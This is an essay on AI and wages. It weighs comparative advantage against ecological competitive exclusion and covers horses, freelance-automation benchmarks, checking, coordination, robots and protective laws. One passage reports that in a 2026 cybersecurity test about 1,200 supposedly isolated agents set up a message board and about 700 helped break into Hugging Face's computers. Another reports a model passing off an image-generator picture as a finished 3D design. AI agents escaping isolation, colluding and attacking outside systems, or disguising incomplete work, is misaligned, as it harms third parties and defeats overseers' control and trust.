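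In a world without AI, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people starve, labour becomes scarce and wages recover. AI that can replace people removes this floor. If a wage is too low for a person but more than covers the cost of running another AI copy, companies will go on adding copies, and the wage will go on falling until it only just covers that cost. The demons in the tank multiplied in the same way until the food was only just enough to replace them. Barnett expects AI to need less energy than people for the same work, so this new floor would be lower than the old one. He puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. (This is a forecast about wages only. He expects that people could live well on other income, such as dividends or welfare payments.)

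Smith agrees with more of this than his essay's title suggests. He says that comparative advantage protects people only if something limits AI without limiting people, and energy does not qualify, because people need it too. If energy were the only limit on compute, it might be profitable to let people starve. He hopes that chips will remain hard to make for other reasons, and cites Rock's law, according to which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

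In a 2024 email exchange with Noah Smith (Newman, *Conversation with Noah Smith*), the programmer Steve Newman asked why someone who wanted only to maximize wealth would spend anything on keeping people alive instead of building more chip factories. He argued that if the newest kind of factory became too expensive, the same person could build more of the older kind. Smith accepted the point about older factories and said that the answer to the larger question depends on technology. They agreed that people would have plenty of work if there were a natural or legal limit on AI. If AI replaced every human skill, much of the population could become destitute without such a limit or some way of sharing the wealth.

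### How much capital and technology help

In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) objects that Barnett treats AI as a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute would have to replace the same number of people in every job. If an AI system can do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists, it is an imperfect substitute, and people can gain by specializing in economics. Even university graduates are imperfect substitutes for people without degrees.

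Tabarrok is right that this makes people more productive, but it does not remove the limit on their pay. The AI in the care example is also an imperfect substitute, since it is worth 100 people in research but 10 in care. A carer's hourly wage still cannot exceed a tenth of the price of an AI-hour. Tabarrok acknowledges that wages may fall if AI makes what people produce so abundant that its price drops faster than output per worker rises.

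He relies more on technology and capital. Farmers still earn a living even though food has become much cheaper, because machines let each of them produce much more. AI should lead to more inventions of this kind and attract investment in equipment that people can use. Barnett accepts that this could keep wages up for a long time.

The difficulty is that investors can also put their money into equipment that needs no people. A comment under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the decline of working horses, includes a simple model of this choice. Some capital helps people work, some runs fully automated production, and investors move it to wherever it earns more. If capital accounts for a share $k$ of the output of human work, wages grow at the rate

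$$g_w = \frac{g_h - k\,g_r}{1-k}$$

where $g_h$ is how fast the technology that people use improves and $g_r$ is how fast full automation improves. With $k$ at one third, human technology has to improve at least a third as fast as automation to keep wages from falling. If it improves by 2 percent a year and automation by 12, wages fall by 3 percent a year and halve in about 23 years. People's tools get better every year in this example, but people have fewer of them, because automation offers investors a higher return. Restrepo's guarantee about total wages does not apply, since capital is another scarce resource that workers need.

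Brian Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that when AI makes something cheaper, customers spend or invest the money they save elsewhere. Demand for human labour would disappear only if none of that money reached a person at any point in any supply chain. So far, many people have received some of it. American industries that buy the most software pay out 67 percent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least.

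Albrecht also calculates a lower limit. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy completely, and workers receive 30 percent of what customers spend on the rest. Labour's share of income would then be

$$0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.045$$

or 4.5 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of income today, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold for total wages to be as high as before. That is possible, but the calculation assumes that customers keep spending 15 percent of their money on work that people do, and it does not show how many people could live on the proceeds.

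### Horses

*The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026) quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who suggests that workers worried about AI ask themselves whether they are coal or a horse. The steam engine made coal more valuable, while engines eventually replaced horses. The economist Wassily Leontief had already compared workers with horses in 1966.

Demand for horses survived both canals and railways. A horse can pull 50 times as much cargo on a towpath as on a road, but England's canals made transport so much cheaper that people moved far more goods, and demand for horses held up. Railways then destroyed the long-distance coach trade. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled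 between 1851 and 1901. Albrecht reports that the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, only about 3 million horses and mules remained on American farms.

The essay on horses uses a calculation to explain why comparative advantage did not save them. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight (5 tons for one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or move 50 ton-miles. In the time it takes to plough an acre, the horse could move 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If a farmer with three acres to plough gives one of them to the horse, the tractor has time to move an extra 10 ton-miles. At 10 cents a ton-mile, that makes the horse worth $1 a day. If the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

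Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, as the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. But Smith thinks the decisive costs were urban land for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals. Relying on AI to make life cheaper carries a similar risk, since a low wage may buy plenty of what AI produces but not cover the rent.

Tabarrok gives several reasons why people may fare better than horses did. Engines were far better than horses at nearly everything horses did, which left horses little to specialize in. Horses couldn't drive tractors or learn new trades, and their owners spent the money they saved on things horses couldn't provide. People can use new tools, and those who own AI can choose to buy from other people. These are good reasons to expect a slower or smaller decline, but they don't guarantee that a person's work will be worth more than it costs to live.

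In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, Lowenstein concludes from the same history that neither trade based on comparative advantage nor competition between superintelligent systems is likely to protect people.

### Who does the work and who can live on it

Comparative advantage and competitive exclusion are compatible, because the first concerns how to divide work among the competitors that are present and the second concerns whether each competitor gets enough to maintain its numbers. As long as the farmer had a horse, he was right to plough the third acre with it, and he was also right not to replace it when it died.

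The same thing happened in the tank of microbes, where a specialist died out even though it was 50 percent better than the demon at using its one nutrient. It had both the absolute and the comparative advantage in using that nutrient, but it didn't get enough food to replace itself.

For people, the second question is whether the wage covers the cost of living. If that cost is $s$ for each hour worked, the limit on wages means that people can live on their work only if

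$$p \ge \frac{m}{h}\,s$$

The bookkeeper's $40 a day for food and shelter is $5 an hour over an eight-hour day. AI is ten times as productive as a person at care, so a carer can support herself only if an AI-hour costs at least $50. If AI becomes ten times better at care and nothing else changes, that threshold rises to $500. Carers keep their comparative advantage only if AI also improves at research. Even then, only a higher price for AI-hours, cheaper living or more productive carers can offset the change in this formula.

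The long-run outcome depends on whether companies can keep adding AI. If they can, the price of an hour of AI work falls to its running cost, and people can live on care work only if a unit of care costs no more to produce with a person than with AI. The microbes faced the same test, and comparative advantage does not help anyone pass it. If companies can't keep adding AI, the price stays above the running cost, and the difference can support people who would fail the test. If AI costs $2 an hour to run, the carers would need a shortage severe enough to keep the price at $50 an hour.

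## Which specialist roles people might keep

By the same formula, cheap compute harms workers least in jobs where AI is only a little more productive than a person, or where it needs an enormous amount of compute to keep up. Researchers have suggested that these jobs include physical work, checking AI output and coordinating teams. Some customers may also prefer a human for reasons unrelated to ability or cost.

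### AI on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and its score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

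When *Remote Labor Index* introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored less than 3 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score.

This rise may already have changed what makes sense for a client. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on a project. Suppose a client lets AI try every $600 project at that price, and pays a freelancer whenever it fails. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, AI saves an average of $95 in fees per project, which is less than it costs. At 41.3 percent it saves $248, which leaves $98 to pay someone to check whether the work is good enough. (This assumes that Fable 5.2 costs the same as Fable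 5, and that it succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones.)

Projects that take people longer are no safer from automation. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents' success rate did not fall as the time a person needed increased. The agents still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would have taken a person hours.

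Other tests use tasks from inside organizations. Artificial Analysis (2026) had agents carry out multi-step tasks in business software, such as personnel and customer service systems. Zapier, which sells automation software, publishes the *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which scores agents on the records they leave in small simulated companies. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of their research organization's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects.

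| Test | Date | Work | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Remote Labor Index* | October 2025 | Freelance projects | 2.5% |
| Center for AI Safety | July 2026 | The same projects | 15.8% |
| Hinchcliffe | November 2026 | The same projects | 41.3% |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Business software, eight fields | 51% |
| Hong and colleagues | October 2026 | Epoch AI's own work | 65% of the marking scheme |
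| Zapier | Late 2026 | Simulated finance departments | 65% |
| Zapier | Late 2026 | Simulated customer support | 46% |
| Zapier | Late 2026 | Simulated personnel departments | 43% |

The 65 percent score for Epoch AI's work includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean the models could do 65 percent of the jobs. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

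The effects on employment are harder to see. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, looked at jobs gained and lost in American workplaces up to early 2026 and found no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. They note that their model predicts this so early on, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. So AI can take over some freelance projects while creating others, at least for now.

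### Physical work

None of these tests requires an agent to handle physical objects. In the 1980s Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox: it is relatively easy to make computers do things that people find hard, such as mathematics and logic, and very hard to make them do things that people find effortless, such as seeing, walking and handling objects. He argued that evolution has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it.

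*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) cites estimates that a language model needs 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> calculations for a reasoning task, while a robot needs 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> per second to handle objects or navigate. If that is right, a trade-off in the use of compute protects a cleaner's job, because the chips that could replace her for an hour could do a vast amount of office work instead.

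For physical work, Bara drops Restrepo's assumption that enough compute can always replace a person. In his version, output depends on cognitive work $X_c$, physical work $X_p$ and technology $A$:

$$Y = A\,X_c^{1-\beta} X_p^{\beta}$$

If AI takes over all cognitive work but no amount of compute can do some essential physical task, workers keep receiving a share $\beta$ of all income however large the economy becomes, whereas in Restrepo's model their share shrinks towards zero. The economy also grows more slowly because it still depends on human labor. If $\beta$ is one half and compute grows by 20 percent a year while nothing else improves, output grows by only 10 percent a year.

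People can also keep physical work if replacing them is possible but too expensive. Let $\alpha$ be the compute needed to replace an hour of the work, $L$ the hours people spend on it each year, and $Q_{\max}$ the most compute the world will ever have in a year. The work cannot become fully automatic if

$$\alpha L > Q_{\max}$$

Bara gives an example with one cognitive task and one physical task. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10<sup>14</sup> calculations for the cognitive task and 10<sup>21</sup> for the physical one. People work 10<sup>9</sup> hours a year, and compute starts at 10<sup>22</sup> calculations a year and grows by about 22 percent annually. AI can therefore take over the cognitive task after about 12 years and the physical one after about 92. Between those two dates, workers receive half of all income.

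These dates are not reliable. The starting figure of 10<sup>22</sup> appears earlier in the same paper as an estimate of the world's AI capacity, which people normally measure per second. If this figure is also per second, it comes to about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> calculations a year, and AI could take over the physical task in about six years instead of 92. But 10<sup>9</sup> hours is only a year's work for half a million full-time workers. With a billion workers, the wait would be about 44 years.

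The example is more useful for showing how much the difficulty of work affects how long people keep doing it. At this growth rate, compute takes 11.5 years to increase tenfold, so people keep doing work for 11.5 years longer if it needs ten times as much compute. If software lets robots do the same work with a tenth of the compute, they take it over 11.5 years sooner.

Software for robots is improving quickly. RoboDojo tests how well a model can control two robot arms in a simulation. Hinchcliffe reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 percent, in tests that Anthropic ran itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists this progress alongside results in programming and black-hole physics, so one general model is now gaining both physical and intellectual skills. This makes it less likely that physical work will need a separate kind of AI.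 But a robot in a real kitchen will face problems that the simulation's designers did not foresee, and the test does not measure how well a model handles those.

The cost of robots also protects people who do physical work, whether or not Moravec's paradox holds. An operator can copy a model's weights in moments but has to build, move and repair every robot. If a robot costs $100,000 and lasts for 10,000 hours of work, it costs $10 an hour before compute and electricity. A person who works as fast can therefore earn at least $10 an hour. At a price of $10,000, the robot would cost only $1 an hour, so mass production could remove this protection even if the software stopped improving.

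### Checking AI's work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of having AI do a task to fall much faster than the cost of having a person check the result. Compute gets cheaper, but an expert still has only so many hours in a day. They sort work by these two costs, roughly as follows:

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
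|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does it and people check it | Companies may use AI's work unchecked |
| Hard to automate | People do it | People do it, relying on skill they cannot easily explain |

The top row is likely to grow as AI improves. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents do 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human staff. If checking one agent workday took two hours, checking all of them would take each person more than six hours a day. At five agent workdays per human workday, it would take ten hours, which is longer than a normal workday.

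The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to check the freelance projects, but it could not reliably predict whether a client would accept the work. The center adjusted the judge until it agreed with human judges about older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could distinguish better work from worse.

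In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. The model made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file in the right program and look around to catch the fake, and current AI agents are weak at using such programs.

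An AI model that checks another model's work may also miss mistakes because it makes the same ones. In a test described in *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, Toloka, a company that supplies data for AI, found that when two models from different developers failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71 percent of the time, compared with the company's baseline of 30 percent.

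This is good evidence that people are still useful as checkers, but checking may not employ many of them. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company can pay a person to do an hour of work at wage $w$, or pay $q$ for the compute and have a person spend a fraction $v$ of an hour on review and corrections. It uses AI when

$$q + vw < w$$

If $v$ is a tenth, each piece of work then needs 90 percent less human time, so customers would have to buy ten times as much to keep the same number of people employed. They could do that for the same money if compute costs almost nothing, because the price would also fall by 90 percent. But if compute makes up half of the new price, the same spending pays for only half as many human hours.

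Catalini and colleagues call this arrangement "dynamically unstable" because it reduces both the supply of experts and their advantage over AI. People learn to check work by first doing it themselves, so a law firm that gives its junior lawyers' work to AI will eventually run short of senior lawyers. This process may have begun, since studies cited in *Organizing Intelligence* found that junior employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by between 7.7 and 19 percent, while senior employment was stable or rising. Each correction that experts record can also become training data for the AI that replaces them.

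Checking can also stop being a human job when someone finds an easy way to automate it. Anthropic reports that its models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. An ordinary program can check a formal proof step by step, so no mathematician needs to look for gaps in it, though a person may still want to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. People should keep checking work for longer in fields where mistakes take years to appear, such as building design.

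Some people may be paid to take responsibility for AI's work. Catalini and colleagues expect this to become more valuable, because a customer who cannot check the work will pay for a promise of compensation if it goes wrong. But the promise has to come from someone with money, usually an insurer or a large company, and one insurer with a few hundred staff could cover millions of pieces of work. Unless the law makes them pay for the harm, companies may also skip both the check and the insurance when they keep the savings from using unchecked AI and other people suffer most of the harm.

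### Coordinating people and AI

*Organizing Intelligence* distinguishes competence (how well someone does particular tasks) from coordination (how well they help a team work together). Greater competence raises a firm's output at any size, while better coordination lets the firm grow larger before meetings and misunderstandings cancel out the benefit of adding workers.

The most that a firm using both people and AI will pay a person is

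$$w = r + \sum_d \beta_d\,(y_d - y_d^{M})$$

where $r$ is the cost of running one AI copy, $y_d$ is the person's ability in area $d$, $y_d^M$ is the AI's, and $\beta_d$ is what one more point of that ability is worth to the firm. Coordination is one of the areas. A person can therefore earn more than an AI copy costs if her advantages are worth more to the firm than her disadvantages.

Suppose a copy of the AI costs $10 an hour. A manager is 8 points worse than the AI at the firm's tasks, where each point is worth $1 an hour, and 3 points better at coordination, where each point is worth $4 an hour. The firm will pay her up to 10 − 8 + 12 = $14 an hour. If the AI's coordination improves by 2 points, that falls to $6, even though her skills haven't changed and she still coordinates better than the AI.

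The paper also works through an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coordinators are bad at both coding and writing, and would earn only 0.70 working alone, measured against a cost of 1 for running an AI copy. In a team they do much better:

| AI available | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Like an average person at everything | 2.90 | 1.30 |
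| Better than everyone at coding and writing, average at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Coordination becomes the better-paid skill in the last row, but coordinators have lost 80 percent of their pay. If AI then gets good enough at coordination, some or all coordinators lose their jobs, while coders and writers stay employed in a small market.

People can lose their jobs even before AI coordinates as well as they do. For an economy with one type of worker, and under some further conditions, *Organizing Intelligence* shows that firms employ nobody once

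$$\max_d \frac{y_d^H}{y_d^M} + (y_*^H - y_*^M)\ln(1+m) \le \frac{\underline{w}}{r}$$

The first term compares people with AI at the task where people do relatively best. In the second, $y_*^H$ and $y_*^M$ are the coordination scores of people and AI, and $m$ is the best size for a firm that uses only AI. On the right, $\underline{w}$ is the lowest wage people will accept.

In one of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, people score 0.95 for coordination, and they refuse to work for less than 60 percent of what an AI copy costs. When AI scores 0.80 for coordination, the left side is about 0.64, so firms employ people. When AI scores 0.88, the left side falls to 0.60 and firms stop employing them. People still coordinate better than AI, but not by enough to make up for being half as productive.

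There is some evidence that AI agents work badly together today. According to research cited in the paper, a team's output grows with its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much. The larger team may also finish sooner, which this measure doesn't include. In other studies, teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, often because agents misunderstood each other or lost information when passing work on. Human teams have the same problems, so these figures alone don't show that people coordinate better.

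Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other set up a message board, and about 700 of them helped break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Organizing Intelligence* counts this as a failure because the agents weren't doing their assigned work. Still, several hundred agents worked towards one goal without a human manager.

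The evidence about human managers is mixed. The paper describes steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work. It also cites research showing that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar firms, and that the share of managers among their staff is about 15 percent lower. A manager who can direct more AI agents may be worth more to her firm, but the firm may need fewer managers.

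### When the better worker loses the step

People can lose a step of a job to AI even when they do it better, because taking over partway through requires extra checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives an example in which an employer saves time by leaving such a step to AI.

Suppose an accountant has to collect figures from hundreds of files, decide which discrepancies matter, and write a report. The paper gives the following times and success rates for three unnamed steps, which would suit this job:

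| Step | Minutes if the accountant does it | Minutes to check one AI attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the figures | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Judge the discrepancies | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Write the report | 8 | 4 | 90% |

AI tries again until it succeeds, and the accountant checks every attempt. Judging the discrepancies would take AI more than three attempts on average, and she would spend 3.5 ÷ 0.3 = 11.7 minutes checking them. She can do it herself in 6. She should also collect the figures herself, because checking AI's attempts would take 26.3 minutes instead of 25. Only the report is worth leaving to AI, at 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.4 minutes. Dividing the steps this way takes her

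$$25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 \text{ minutes}$$

If AI does all three steps without stopping, it gets everything right in 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 25.65 percent of its attempts. It needs about four attempts, but she spends only 4 minutes checking each finished report:

$$\frac{4}{0.2565} = 15.6 \text{ minutes}$$

AI collects the figures reliably, but checking them separately takes the specialist as long as collecting them. She can avoid that check only by letting AI continue to the next step, which is the one she does best. She therefore loses that step, even though she is much better at it than AI. The work takes less than half as long, mostly because of the time saved on collecting the figures.

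The calculation assumes that she can find any mistake in the earlier steps by checking the finished report for 4 minutes. If she had to go back through the files, each check might take 29 minutes, and four or so attempts would take her 113 minutes in all. She would then do better to keep the first two steps. So the chaining argument is weakest where errors are hard to see in the finished product, which is also where human checkers are most valuable.

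The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the fastest arrangement uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, AI does both and the job takes about 24 minutes. A worker's position in the sequence may therefore protect her for a while, but her employer can sometimes rearrange the work.

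Real jobs seem to follow this pattern. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* used records of what people ask Claude to do and found that the steps AI does tend to be adjacent, and that AI is more likely to do a given step in jobs where it also does the neighbouring ones. The paper also proves that if the times for each step stay the same, a step that AI has taken over does not return to people as AI becomes more reliable at that step or its neighbours.

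### Chess teams

Chess has already had a period when people and computers played better together than either did alone. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Using computers helped both players avoid oversights, which cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

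In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Teams of people and computers did better than even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran several programs on three ordinary computers. They were much weaker players than the grandmasters they beat, but they were good at deciding which program to trust in each position and what to analyze with it next. Kasparov concluded that weak players could beat strong ones by working better with their computers.

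Cramton and Stephen were in effect checking and coordinating AI, and for some years that was worth more than being a grandmaster. Then the programs improved. Suppose a human partner overrules the program ten times and is right six times. She improves six moves and spoils four, so the team gains. With a better program, she might play just as well as before but be right only twice in ten. She would then improve two moves and spoil eight, and the team would do better without her.

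People disagree about when this happened, but by the late 2010s, a chess player who overruled the best programs in an ordinary game was much more likely to make a mistake than to correct one. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A skilled person may still find a better opening or direct the computer's search more cleverly, but doing so rarely changes the result.

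Chess is an unusually easy case for computers. The rules never change, a program can play itself millions of times, and everyone can see who won. A human partner should last longer in work such as running a hospital, where nobody can quickly find out whether a decision was right. Even so, chess is a warning against assuming that people will always add something to the machine. The partnership was real, and it lasted perhaps fifteen years. (Professional players still make a living, but only because audiences like to watch people play.)

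### How well the evidence supports each role

The roles below are in order of how well current evidence supports them.

| Role | What protects it | Evidence | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking AI's work | Experts' time is scarce and AI judges are unreliable | Direct tests against human judges | Better AI judges or cheap mechanical tests |
| Physical work | Movement takes a lot of compute, and robots cost money to build | Estimates of compute, but robot skills are improving fast in simulation | Efficient software and cheap robots |
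| Coordination | AI agents work badly in teams | Tests of AI teams, with mixed evidence about managers | AI that coordinates nearly as well as people |
| Taking responsibility | Customers want compensation if AI fails | Mostly theory | Insurers that need few staff, or weak liability laws |
| One step in a longer job | A person does that step better | Current AI use and chess both count against it | AI that does the neighbouring steps reliably |

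Checking comes first because researchers have compared AI with people at this job and found AI much worse. But newer models have already overtaken the ones tested, and the role will shrink as AI makes fewer mistakes. Physical work has weaker evidence behind it but could easily last longer, because robots have to be built one at a time, while a better automated judge can replace checkers everywhere within days of its release.

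Physical work also has room for far more people than checking or coordinating does. An office that once employed fifty people may need only five to check what AI produces, and the other forty-five cannot all become coordinators. If many of them turn to physical work, they will compete for the same jobs and push down pay, even if robots can never do those jobs.

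## What can protect a weaker competitor without a trade-off

Most of the roles considered so far depend on people doing something better or more cheaply than AI. Ecologists know of several other protections for a weaker competitor, which the third premise rules out. Predators may keep the dominant species' numbers down, some places may be out of its reach, or the competitors may be so evenly matched that neither displaces the other. People could also have their own protections, such as laws, a share in the ownership of AI, and customers who want a human.

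### Predators

In an experiment published in 1966, the ecologist Robert Paine removed sea stars (*Pisaster ochraceus*) from a rocky shore. The sea stars had been eating mussels, the strongest competitors for space on the rock. Without the sea stars, the mussels took over, and the number of species living directly on the rock fell from 18 to 9. Ecologists call it keystone predation when a predator helps weaker competitors by preferring to eat a stronger one.

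Many textbooks include the idea, but Gillis, Thomsen and Tonkin (2025), in *Keystone Predation*, found only 25 studies that changed the number of predators mainly to test it. Ten supported it consistently, seven supported it only under some conditions, such as certain temperatures or wave strengths, and eight did not support it. In all eight of those, the competitors could move, so they may have avoided the predator instead of being eaten. Even Paine's result depends on which species are counted, because mussel beds shelter many small animals. If these are included, removing the sea stars can increase the number of species.

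Squirrels in Britain and Ireland provide a larger, unplanned test. North American grey squirrels have replaced native red squirrels in many places, partly because greys carry a virus that does them no harm but usually kills reds. Meanwhile the pine marten, a native predator that people once persecuted, is returning. For *The enemy of my enemy is my friend* (2018), Sheehy, Sutherland and colleagues put baited boxes with sticky strips in Scottish woods and identified 42 martens from DNA in the hairs they collected. Grey squirrels were almost absent where martens were most active, and red squirrels were more common there. The greys seemed not to recognize the danger, because where martens were active, any greys present used the boxes more, while reds used them less.

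Twining, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Habitat mediates coevolved but not novel species interactions*, found the same pattern with cameras in Northern Ireland. Between 2015 and 2020, the estimated chance that a site had martens rose from 27 to 53 percent. The chance rose from 27 to 38 percent for red squirrels and fell from 23 to 11 percent for greys. Neither study was an experiment, but the changes happened in the same places. In conifer plantations, however, which grey squirrels tend to avoid, martens made red squirrels scarcer. A predator that eats both competitors helps the weaker one only if it harms the stronger one more.

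A model by Noonburg and Abrams (2005), in *Transient Dynamics Limit the Effectiveness of Keystone Predation in Bringing about Coexistence*, makes this condition exact. Two species eat the same food, and the same predator eats both. If there are $P$ predators, species $i$ can maintain its numbers only if the amount of food is at least

$$R_i = \frac{d_i + s_i P}{b_i c_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is species $i$'s death rate from other causes, $s_i$ is how easily predators catch it, and $b_i c_i$ is how well it finds food and turns that food into offspring. The species that can persist on less food wins.

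Suppose $b_i c_i$ is 1 for both species, and their death rates are 0.1 and 0.2. Without predators, the first species needs half as much food as the second. If predators catch the first five times as easily, with $s_1$ = 1 and $s_2$ = 0.2, the second needs less food once $P$ exceeds 0.125. At $P$ = 0.2, the first needs 0.3 units and the second needs 0.24. But if both species have an $s$ of 0.2, the first needs 0.1 units less than the second however many predators there are.

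So predators can protect the weaker species only if the stronger one is also easier to catch. That is still a trade-off, although it has nothing to do with skill at finding food. A true Darwinian demon would resist predators at least as well as its rivals do, so predators could not protect them from it.

Coexistence can also fail even when the condition holds. In one of Noonburg and Abrams' simulations, a weaker but less vulnerable competitor arrived, and the stronger one's numbers fell more than a millionfold before recovering. A population in the model can recover from any level above zero, but a real population of a million would have died out.

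### Places the stronger species cannot reach

People began releasing brook trout throughout the southern Rocky Mountains in the late 1800s. According to Taylor et al. (2024), young brook trout typically outcompete the native cutthroat trout for food and space, and in many places the cutthroat has disappeared. Most of the remaining cutthroat populations live in headwaters above barriers that brook trout have not passed. Their location protects them, and they would probably lose to brook trout if the barriers came down.

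Barriers sometimes fail because brook trout get past them or people illegally release brook trout upstream. In simulations of 309 isolated populations of Colorado River cutthroat trout, climate change alone wiped out one population by 2080, while climate change and brook trout together wiped out 122 when managers did nothing.

A refuge can't protect a weaker competitor from a demon that can reach every place. Against an ordinary competitor, a refuge protects only as many individuals as it can hold, so Bardi's forecast that people would keep the temperate and polar regions implies a smaller human population.

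Refuges are also less reliable in an economy than in a river. Suppose a town bans AI, and its bookkeepers go on charging $40 a day while AI does the same work elsewhere for $5. If their clients sell furniture to the rest of the country, those clients compete with firms that have lower costs. The clients may go out of business, and the bookkeepers may then lose their jobs without any AI entering the town.

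### Competitors that are exactly equal

Two perfectly matched competitors can coexist for a long time because neither has an advantage. The ecologist Stephen Hubbell built his neutral theory of biodiversity on this idea. It assumes that every individual has the same prospects regardless of its species, so numbers rise and fall only by chance. But in a closed community, chance eventually eliminates all but one species, and each one's probability of being the survivor equals its starting share of the individuals.

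Purves and Turnbull (2010), in *Different but equal*, object that real species differ in almost everything one can measure, so equality would require all the differences to cancel out perfectly. They use lifespan and seed production as an example. If a plant makes $\alpha$ seeds a year and its yearly death rate is $\mu$, it makes on average

$$F = \frac{\alpha}{\mu}$$

seeds in its life. A short-lived plant with 5 seeds a year and a death rate of 0.5 makes 10, and so does a long-lived one with 1 seed a year and a death rate of 0.1. The two are equal.

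Now suppose a drier climate adds 0.1 to both death rates. The short-lived plant then makes 5/0.6 = 8.3 seeds and the long-lived one makes 1/0.2 = 5. This gives the short-lived plant a large advantage, which compounds with every generation. Purves and Turnbull conclude that exact equality is extremely unlikely and would not last. Coexistence is much more robust if a species does better when it becomes rare, because it can then recover from a disadvantage.

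A demon is by definition not equal to its rivals, so the equality that neutral theory assumes can't protect them. Such equality would give people little protection from AI either, because an employer who finds a person and an AI model equally good value this year will probably prefer the model after its next price cut.

### Laws that reserve work or limit AI

The law can keep people employed in work that a machine or a customer could do just as well. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own fuel since 1949, so its filling stations still employ attendants. Oregon largely lifted a similar ban in 2023, after about seventy years. Some newer laws restrict AI directly. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work.

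Reserving work for people protects jobs more reliably than livelihoods. New Jersey's ban ensures that somebody gets paid to pump fuel, but how much they earn depends on minimum-wage laws and on how many other people want the job, which might be a great many if AI took over most office work. Therapists could still lose jobs under the Illinois law, because a therapist who no longer does her own paperwork can see more patients, and the state may then need fewer therapists.

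A law, like a predator, helps the weaker competitor only if it burdens the stronger one more. Some rules that look protective would burden the weaker one more. Suppose a state requires everyone who gives tax advice to pass an exam that costs $10,000 to prepare for. Each human adviser would pay this, while a developer would pay it once for a model with 10 million copies, or a tenth of a cent per copy.

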